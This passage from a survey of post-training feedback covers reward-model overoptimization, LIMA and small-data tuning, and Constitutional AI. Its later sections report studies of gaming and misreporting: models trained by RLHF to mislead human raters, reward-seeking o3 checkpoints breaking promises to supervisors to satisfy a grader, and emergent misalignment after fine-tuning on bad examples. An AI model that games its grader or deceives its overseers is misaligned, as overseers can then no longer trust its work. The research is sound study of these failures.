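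When Aouad and colleagues then added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, mostly on close calls, the gains followed much the same curve. For the smallest reward model, an ordinary logarithm fitted the results about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The simulated raters shared the same preferences, so they disagreed only because of errors, which more labels can average out.

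Human raters also disagree because they want different things. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels cannot distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones. With one vote per comparison, both cases look the same in the dataset. Even with many votes, two equal scores could mean that nobody has a preference or that two groups have strong, opposite preferences. More labels would separate these possibilities only if the dataset recorded who gave each label.

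Some labels may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to choices that raters make only because the task requires one. A developer who collected more choices of the last kind would learn more about how people respond to the task but nothing about what they want.

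Wang and colleagues traced part of their flat results to style. StackExchange voters tend to favour longer answers, and the reward models learned this preference first. Early in training, a model picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Further training raised the second figure and made the model rely less on length, but this lowered its scores on tests whose raters favoured longer answers. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more data still did not help. The correction made little difference on the test built from trained annotators' judgments, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

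### Accurate judges that train worse models

A reward model's accuracy is how often it ranks two answers correctly, regardless of the gap between their scores. Scores of 2 and 0 count the same as scores of 0.51 and 0.50. The gap matters in reinforcement learning, which strengthens an answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, so the language model barely changes when the scores are nearly equal.

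*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested a perfectly accurate reward model, made by squeezing the scores of the experiment's true reward closer together without changing their order. It trained a worse language model than less accurate reward models did. Training methods that rescale the scores within each group of answers, as Hou and colleagues did, should be less affected by squeezed scores.

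A second difficulty is that developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while the language model's answers change as it trains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this problem in creative writing, using language models as judges that read two stories and picked the better one. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on stories written by people, then used the judges to train other models to write. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better writing model.

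Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that answered at once, but the models trained with them wrote worse in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

Larger judges tended to train better writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered at once with a 14-billion-parameter one raised a 4-billion-parameter writer's Elo rating from 1,467 to 1,630, equivalent to winning 72% of comparisons. Across all runs with judges that answered at once, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling the writer's size with a gain of about 176. A developer with the budget to enlarge only one would have had reason to consider the judge, particularly since users never have to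 run it.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, not a person, rated these stories. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of judge, and preferred one kind's stories in 42 pairs and the other's in 38. Variety also fell despite high ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the writer opened with the same line.

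## What happens when training pushes too hard on a learned reward

The feedback used to train a reward model affects how long a language model can train against it before overoptimization sets in. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization and fitted formulas to it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### A reward model in place of people

Following real quality through a training run takes a great many human judgments, because each change is small. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by building the whole experiment out of models:

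1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model.
2. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
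4. They optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

Optimizing against the proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling made the gold score rise and then fall, while the proxy score kept climbing. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, with no further training.

One riddle in the test set was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a garbled description of a tornado highest, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a passable one about potholes. Results on single questions are erratic, and the gold score declines smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

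### Two curves and their peaks

The formulas measure how far the language model has moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, d depends only on n. It is about 1.2 for 10 answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The fitted curves are

Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural. A score of zero is the starting model's average, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as d grows. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000, and it still fit. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

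The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is

α − β log d − β

which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, or

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting this value of log d into the formula turns the bracket into α − β(α/β − 1), which equals β. The highest gold score is therefore βd, or β exp(α/β − 1).

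Because β appears in an exponent, small changes in it can have a large effect on the peak. In an illustrative case with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8, at a distance of 4.5. Cutting β to 0.3 raises the peak to about 3.1 and moves it to a distance of 10.3. The same cut would raise the best-of-n peak only from 0.63 to 0.83.

| Distance d | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 0.3 |
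|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 3.01 |
| 16 | −1.74 | 2.69 |

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps. The distance d therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and each row of the table takes about twice as much reinforcement learning as the row above. Going from a distance of 4 to 8 takes the same amount of training with either reward model, but it lowers the gold score by 0.44 with the weaker one and raises it by 0.67 with the better one.

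### What labels and size did to the curves

When Gao and colleagues enlarged the proxy while keeping 90,000 labels, β fell by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. A larger reward model therefore helped little early in a run, but it made the later decline start later and proceed more gently. A developer planning only a short run would have had little reason to pay for a larger model.

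More labels also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Larger models needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to cross the threshold, but the researchers warn that this finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of the setup.

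Extra compute did not make up for the missing labels. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons take as much training as one pass through 8,000. Random guessing gives a reward model a log loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

At a few dollars per comparison, 2,000 labels cost less than $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer. The threshold may matter more for rare situations, because a general dataset of a million comparisons could easily contain only a few hundred about, say, users in a mental health crisis.

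Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how many labels they were trained on. If that is right, a developer can use a larger reward model instead of more labels to gain robustness, much as Stiennon and colleagues' figures suggest is possible for accuracy.

Enlarging the language model had less effect. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, as Hou and colleagues later found with larger models. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also similar. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable model might have found the reward model's faults sooner. But the researchers tried only two sizes, both small by current standards.

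### Compute with a negative marginal value

The slope α − β log d − β is the marginal value of moving the language model a little further. With the reward model fixed, the slope falls throughout the run, reaching zero at the peak and turning negative after it. More compute can therefore undo earlier gains, unlike in the earlier example of a developer dividing $100,000, where compute had diminishing returns but always added something.

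Compute and feedback quality are therefore complements in this part of training. In the illustrative case, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 adds 0.14 to the gold score at a distance of 2, 0.55 at a distance of 4 and 1.66 at a distance of 8. A better reward model is worth more to a developer who can afford more reinforcement learning, so cheaper compute can justify spending more on feedback.

A developer who stops at the peak avoids the loss, but extra compute then adds nothing. The peak is hard to locate because the proxy score keeps rising past it, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula even for the proxy score. To locate it, the developer needs judgments of the model's current answers from a source other than the proxy. Part of the value of human feedback is therefore in helping the developer decide when to stop. Poor checks can let a bad version through, as happened with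 the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025.

In this experiment, the KL penalty had the same effect as ending the run sooner. Training settled earlier, at a smaller distance from the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depends on the training settings, so it is less certain than the other results.

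Better labels can help in two ways, because two kinds of error are at work. The first is noise. Suppose that a proxy score is the true score plus an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, and the expected real gain is

gain in proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

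where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind wastes optimization but never makes the true score fall, so it cannot explain the downturn.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the second kind of error, which appears when the answers no longer resemble the training data. If the longer answer was nearly always the better one in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any the labelers saw, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. Labeling these overlong answers would correct the error directly, whereas relabeling the old pairs more carefully would do little.

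Developers can get such labels by working in rounds, collecting fresh comparisons on the current model's answers and training a new reward model before going on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if α and β stay the same in every round. Splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds adds

βd log k

to the gold score. With β at 0.4, one run to a distance of 8 scores 1.35, and two rounds of 4 score 3.56. That is more than the better reward model achieved in a single run of the same length. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good on the new answers as the first was on the old ones, which probably means buying a full new batch of labels each time. It must also break down for large k, and the researchers did not test it. The experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which crowdworkers preferred the model trained on comparisons from successive versions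 of the assistant, points the same way.

### Ensembles and training without a reward model

An ensemble of reward models uses extra compute to get more out of the same labels. The developer trains several models that differ only in their random starting settings, then scores each answer cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest score. Where the models have learned the same thing from the labels, their scores agree, so the cautious score is close to what any one model would give. On unfamiliar answers their scores tend to differ, so an answer that one model rates too highly usually still gets a low score.

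Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in 2023 in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They reused the gold-model design and added a version in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Cautious scoring almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, with or without the wrong labels. In reinforcement learning it reduced the problem, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the decline without reducing performance. This doesn't fit well with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty does no more than stopping training early, but it supports their suspicion that that finding depends on the settings.

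In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. But even the better ensembles did not stop the language model from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Reward models trained on the same comparisons share the gaps in that data, so extra compute can reveal where the labels leave the answer open but not a mistake that every member has learned.

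Other methods use no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model itself so that, compared with the starting model, the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Overoptimization still occurs, even though there is no separate score for the model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) and found the same rise and fall in quality as the model moved away from its starting point. Quality often began to drop before training had gone through all the comparisons once. The change in an answer's probability acts as a hidden reward, and a limited set of comparisons determines that reward no more precisely than it determines an explicit one.

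### When the labelers are the weak point

The gold model leaves out much of what makes human feedback difficult. Its scores are always consistent, whereas human labelers often disagree. The gold model, the proxies and the language model all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share the same errors, and a proxy may match a related model more easily than it would match people. Gao and colleagues used one set of prompts and mostly default settings, though they saw similar-looking curves in a second project. The shape of the curves is therefore more trustworthy than any particular value of α or β.

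They say the experiment's main omission is the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which can arise when a labeler chooses an answer that merely looks right. The experiment does capture the gap between a reward model and the labels.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this second gap by giving people a few minutes to judge either answers to questions about a long passage or programs written to solve a set problem. The researchers knew which answers were correct. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

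The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a perfect one, which rewarded the model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the reward did not encourage the model to explain its answers well, so people often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. A developer who measured progress by human approval would have rejected the better training signal.

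Such errors change the value of an additional label. More judgments from the same hurried raters would make a reward model better at predicting what convinces them, and longer training would then produce answers that convince them more often. Money is better spent on more time per judgment, better tools (which helped in the Skywork project) and, where possible, tests that do not depend on anyone's impression.

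### Models that reason about the grader

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that later systems might do so and warned that the curves could then stop fitting. More recent work has looked for an early form of such manipulation in training runs graded by programs as well as by models of human preference.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A simple game-playing program can do this without any concept of a reward, for example by steering a boat in circles to collect points. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the conclusion. A model that considers rigging a software test, concludes that a grader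 would probably notice, and solves the problem honestly is reward-seeking, even though it hasn't hacked anything.

The second case is hard to detect because the behaviour is what the developer wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to expose it. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. A model that follows its developers should behave differently from one that follows the grader.

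They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they said that it rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the striking result is how much the rate fell when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty.

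A second set of tests used harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, late versions of the model sided with the grader against users or developers more than early versions did. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little between early and late versions, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

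The finding may not hold for every model. The forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference, but so could the choice of training tasks.

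If reward-seeking grows with training, the case for spending more on the usual feedback is weaker. A model that correctly predicts its grader already earns the full reward, so more graded examples give training nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the range of training examples, the usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, may fail for this reason. Spending on finding out why a model behaves well could then be worth more than spending on additional labels.

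Accurate grading does not rule out unwanted habits either. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track traits that the reward never mentions. For a trait that can be read off an answer, the change in its average level after a training step is

change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how much of the trait an answer has, ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the user, and that a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as probable and the rest 0.8 times. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 60%. It makes no difference whether the agreement caused the high rewards or merely accompanied them.

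Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test, after only 1,600 training questions. Better labels would not have helped, because the grading was already flawless. The problem was that the questions made copying the suggestion an easy way for a weak model to earn reward.

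Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that spread misaligned traits. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more common as training continues, because following the grader's preferences earns high scores in many environments.

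## LIMA and instruction tuning on about a thousand examples

A developer who stops after supervised fine-tuning has no reward to overoptimize. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta AI and three universities tested how good a chatbot could be with such fine-tuning alone. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without collecting preference comparisons or doing reinforcement learning. At the time, other developers were using tens of thousands to millions of examples for this kind of fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning.

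### The thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts answered in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit and 50 items from a public collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves. They kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers and filtered out any that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. Thirteen of the examples had answers that refused a harmful request in whole or in part.

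LIMA's 1,000 answers contain more text than InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations because they averaged about 685 tokens each, compared with 38 for InstructGPT's. Users of the three websites had already written about 90% of LIMA's text for free.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They could also call a tie.

| Other system | LIMA's answer equal or better | Other system's answer better |
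|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |

LIMA's answers were at least as good as Bard's in 58% of comparisons, but that figure counts ties in LIMA's favour, and Bard won more comparisons than it lost. LIMA beat DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, but the two started from different pretrained models, so the result does not show that RLHF adds nothing. Zhou and colleagues did not try RLHF after training on their thousand examples.

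Alpaca 65B is a cleaner comparison because it is the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA, so tuning on 1,000 good examples worked better than tuning on 52 times as many of lower quality.

### More of the same, or something new

The researchers next varied the training data for a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, filtering for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Training on the filtered examples also led to clearly higher grades than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The grade stayed flat as the researchers repeatedly doubled the filtered set, up to 16 times its original size.

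The grading scale limits what a developer can conclude from this plateau. Its descriptions mention relevance, clarity, completeness and detail but not accuracy, and a 6 differs from a 5 mostly in layout, such as headings and bullet points. If extra examples had made the model correct more often, the grades might hardly have changed.

Adding a few examples of a new kind of response had a large effect on LIMA. Its original training data contained only single exchanges, and in live conversations 15 of its 42 replies failed. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. In another test, they added six examples with a required structure, such as a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan to a given outline, although it had seen no marketing plans in training.

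The value of another demonstration therefore depends more on whether it shows a new kind of response than on how many demonstrations the developer already has. Hand-picking may matter less than LIMA's results suggest. For *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. Models trained on these examples consistently outperformed models trained on LIMA's. However, the answers were judged by language models, which often favour longer answers.

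### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes expert answers, jokes, insults and homework. If tuning only teaches the model which of these to sound like, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

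If the hypothesis is true, the first thousand demonstrations are extremely valuable, but another thousand would add almost nothing unless they covered a missing format. At an assumed $100 each, a thousand demonstrations would cost $100,000 regardless of model size, so their share of total cost would fall as models grew. A developer who wanted a more capable assistant would do best to spend the next dollar on pretraining. LIMA used no preference comparisons, so the hypothesis doesn't cover their value, and separate experiments are needed to decide how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons.

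### Style without substance

In the same month as LIMA, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that a model can get high ratings from people through style alone. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, the models did no better than before the tuning, and sometimes did worse. One answer to a technical question followed the structure of ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but was completely wrong.

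These results fit the hypothesis that a model's ability comes mainly from pretraining. More imitation data left the ratings flat, whereas a larger pretrained model raised both the ratings and the test scores. But the results also weaken the main evidence for LIMA, which came from crowd workers' overall impressions too. Narrow data did raise a measured skill, as training on about 6,000 machine-written questions and answers about Wikipedia facts brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on a test of the same kind.

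Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested directly whether gains stop after a thousand examples. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the answer. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps, and found that accuracy roughly followed a power law,

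accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by 1.15, and one more example would add about a sixth as much at 10,000 examples as at 1,000. The marginal value would keep falling without reaching zero, though the formula must fail as accuracy nears 100%.

Errors of format stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors of reasoning kept falling as the data grew.

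The same researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the maths-trained copy got 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same test questions, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84% of the time and the maths-trained copy's less than 1% of the time.

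### A thousand examples of reasoning

In early 2025 two projects revived the idea in mathematics, a subject where Raghavendra and colleagues had found clear gains from more data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each, and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They then fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 questions and Gemini's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, and on MATH500, a broader set of competition problems.

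| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1, random choice | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| s1, careful choice | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| s1, whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 |

The full pool beat the carefully chosen subset by one problem on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 13 percentage points worse to 20 better, so the other 58,000 examples may have helped. The two scored about the same on MATH500. The DeepSeek model's results suggest that much larger datasets still improve performance on AIME, the harder test, though its examples also came from a different teacher model.

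Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 examples and reached 57.1% on AIME 2024. The model had scored 16.5% in their evaluation before fine-tuning. An older Qwen model of the same size, whose pretraining data was weaker in mathematics, scored 10.0% after training on the same examples. Demonstrations and pretraining were complements here, since the examples were far more effective on the model with stronger mathematical pretraining.

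Both results started from a model that had already been through ordinary post-training, so they don't show that a thousand human-written examples can make a reasoning model from scratch. Nor did humans write all the examples. Gemini wrote all the solutions for s1, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 wrote many of those for LIMO, so the examples passed on abilities that other developers had produced largely by spending on compute. Selecting the examples also took compute. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and used models to discard the easy ones, and Muennighoff and colleagues generated all 59,000 solutions before choosing. Training on 1,000 examples instead of 59,000 cut the processor time from 394 hours to 7, saving about $1,200 at $3 an hour.

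### Tests in 2026

Some of the disagreement came from vague wording. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "superficial" with a quantity they could estimate:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

The hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many hard tasks if it can call a pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters.

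The pretrained Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.2% on grade-school maths with a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes). None of the three pretrained models in the study had scored above 30% without help. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. Good performance can therefore require little information even when the last few points require far more, which reconciles LIMA with much of what Raghavendra and colleagues found.

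However, the length of a program does not account for the work of finding it. Full post-training also produced better results than the researchers could get from a pretrained model. With SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, although its post-training had included practice material for that test.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six open models before and after post-training. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity could distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The model's own answers were much less accurate and often ranked the texts the wrong way round, and post-training made them worse on average. But when models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several pretrained models had got wrong. In both cases, the models already had most of the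 information before post-training, as the hypothesis predicts, and tuning changed how they used it. That change matters a great deal for honesty because a model can represent the truth and still answer falsely.

The evidence on longer tasks conflicts. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a software agent went from solving 6.2% of problems to 57.8% as its training set grew from nothing to 60,000 examples, with gains flattening only after 48,000. *LIMI* (2025) reports 73.5% on a different test of agents after training on 78 examples, against 47.8% for a model trained on 10,000. The tests and starting models differ too much for these results to resolve the conflict.

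Developers' practice falls between these extremes. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering more than ten million instruction-response pairs down to fewer than 100,000. The final set, which includes extra examples made for the kinds of request the model handled badly, is about a hundred times the size of LIMA's but less than 1% of what the developer had collected.

### A few thousand bad examples

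Small datasets can make a model worse just as efficiently. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as educational, so the intentions the examples implied the assistant had seem to have mattered more than the code.

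*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on sets of 6,000 bad answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

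Their explanation resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis. Pretraining leaves a model able to imitate villains as well as experts, and bad examples strengthen characters it can already play. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in the retrained models. The form of the examples also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that human-written web documents with villainous themes did not reliably cause the effect, but machine-written instructions and responses based on the same content did.

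Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000. Mild misconduct appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona was already more active at 5%, before any misconduct showed up in behavioral tests. Repairing the model took much less data than damaging it. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misconduct on the main test, although some kinds of misconduct on a wider set of tests did not fully return to normal levels.

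Small datasets can also weaken a model's safety training. All this raises the value of checking examples relative to buying more, particularly near the end of training, where the OpenAI researchers advise developers to concentrate their checks. Only about 54% of the solutions in s1's 1,000 selected examples were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning. Failed attempts at a correct solution are probably less harmful than deliberately bad advice, but the researchers' three tests covered only mathematics and science and would not have detected a change in the model's conduct.

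### Rare and hostile prompts

Training on a thousand examples gave LIMA a consistent tone and well-organised answers but did not make it robust. When asked to order a pizza, LIMA answered "Sure", gave a link, and explained that it could not place the order because it did not have the user's credit card details. This answer falsely suggested that LIMA was able to order pizza, a kind of error Askell and colleagues had warned about.

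LIMA safely answered 80% of the 30 sensitive prompts in the test set. When the user meant harm, it safely answered only 6 of 10 prompts, and it was more likely to fail if the bad intent was implied. One user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep the dog quiet, and LIMA gave advice on a sedative. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile prompt or an unlucky random draw during generation can often produce a weak answer.

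Models trained on small datasets can also differ in ways that benchmark scores don't measure. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) examined how well 3-billion-parameter models recover after being led into a faulty line of reasoning. Models trained on 600 or 800 examples from LIMO varied widely in this ability even when their benchmark scores were similar, while those trained on more than 8,000 examples varied very little. The smaller datasets did not always produce worse models.

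Tests as small as LIMA's cannot show that a model is safe in rare cases. A model that fails on one sensitive prompt in ten would still pass all 30 in LIMA's test set about 4% of the time. A developer needs about 3,000 test prompts, three times the size of LIMA's training set, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in a thousand prompts.

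## Replacing human labels with AI feedback

Covering rare and hostile prompts takes far more judgments than the thousand examples used to fine-tune LIMA. Developers have to pay human labelers for each judgment, and the labelers have to read, and often provoke, offensive or dangerous text. With AI feedback, developers pay for compute instead, and a model applies written principles to as many answers as the budget allows.

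### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this approach to make an Anthropic assistant less harmful. They started from an assistant that RLHF had taught only to be helpful, so it tended to go along with harmful requests. The first stage turned its bad answers into good examples:

1. The assistant answered a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
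2. A standard instruction told it to identify what was harmful in its answer. It wrote that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. A second instruction told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the hack.
4. The assistant went through this cycle four times for each prompt, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

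The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the criticism and asked only for a revision.

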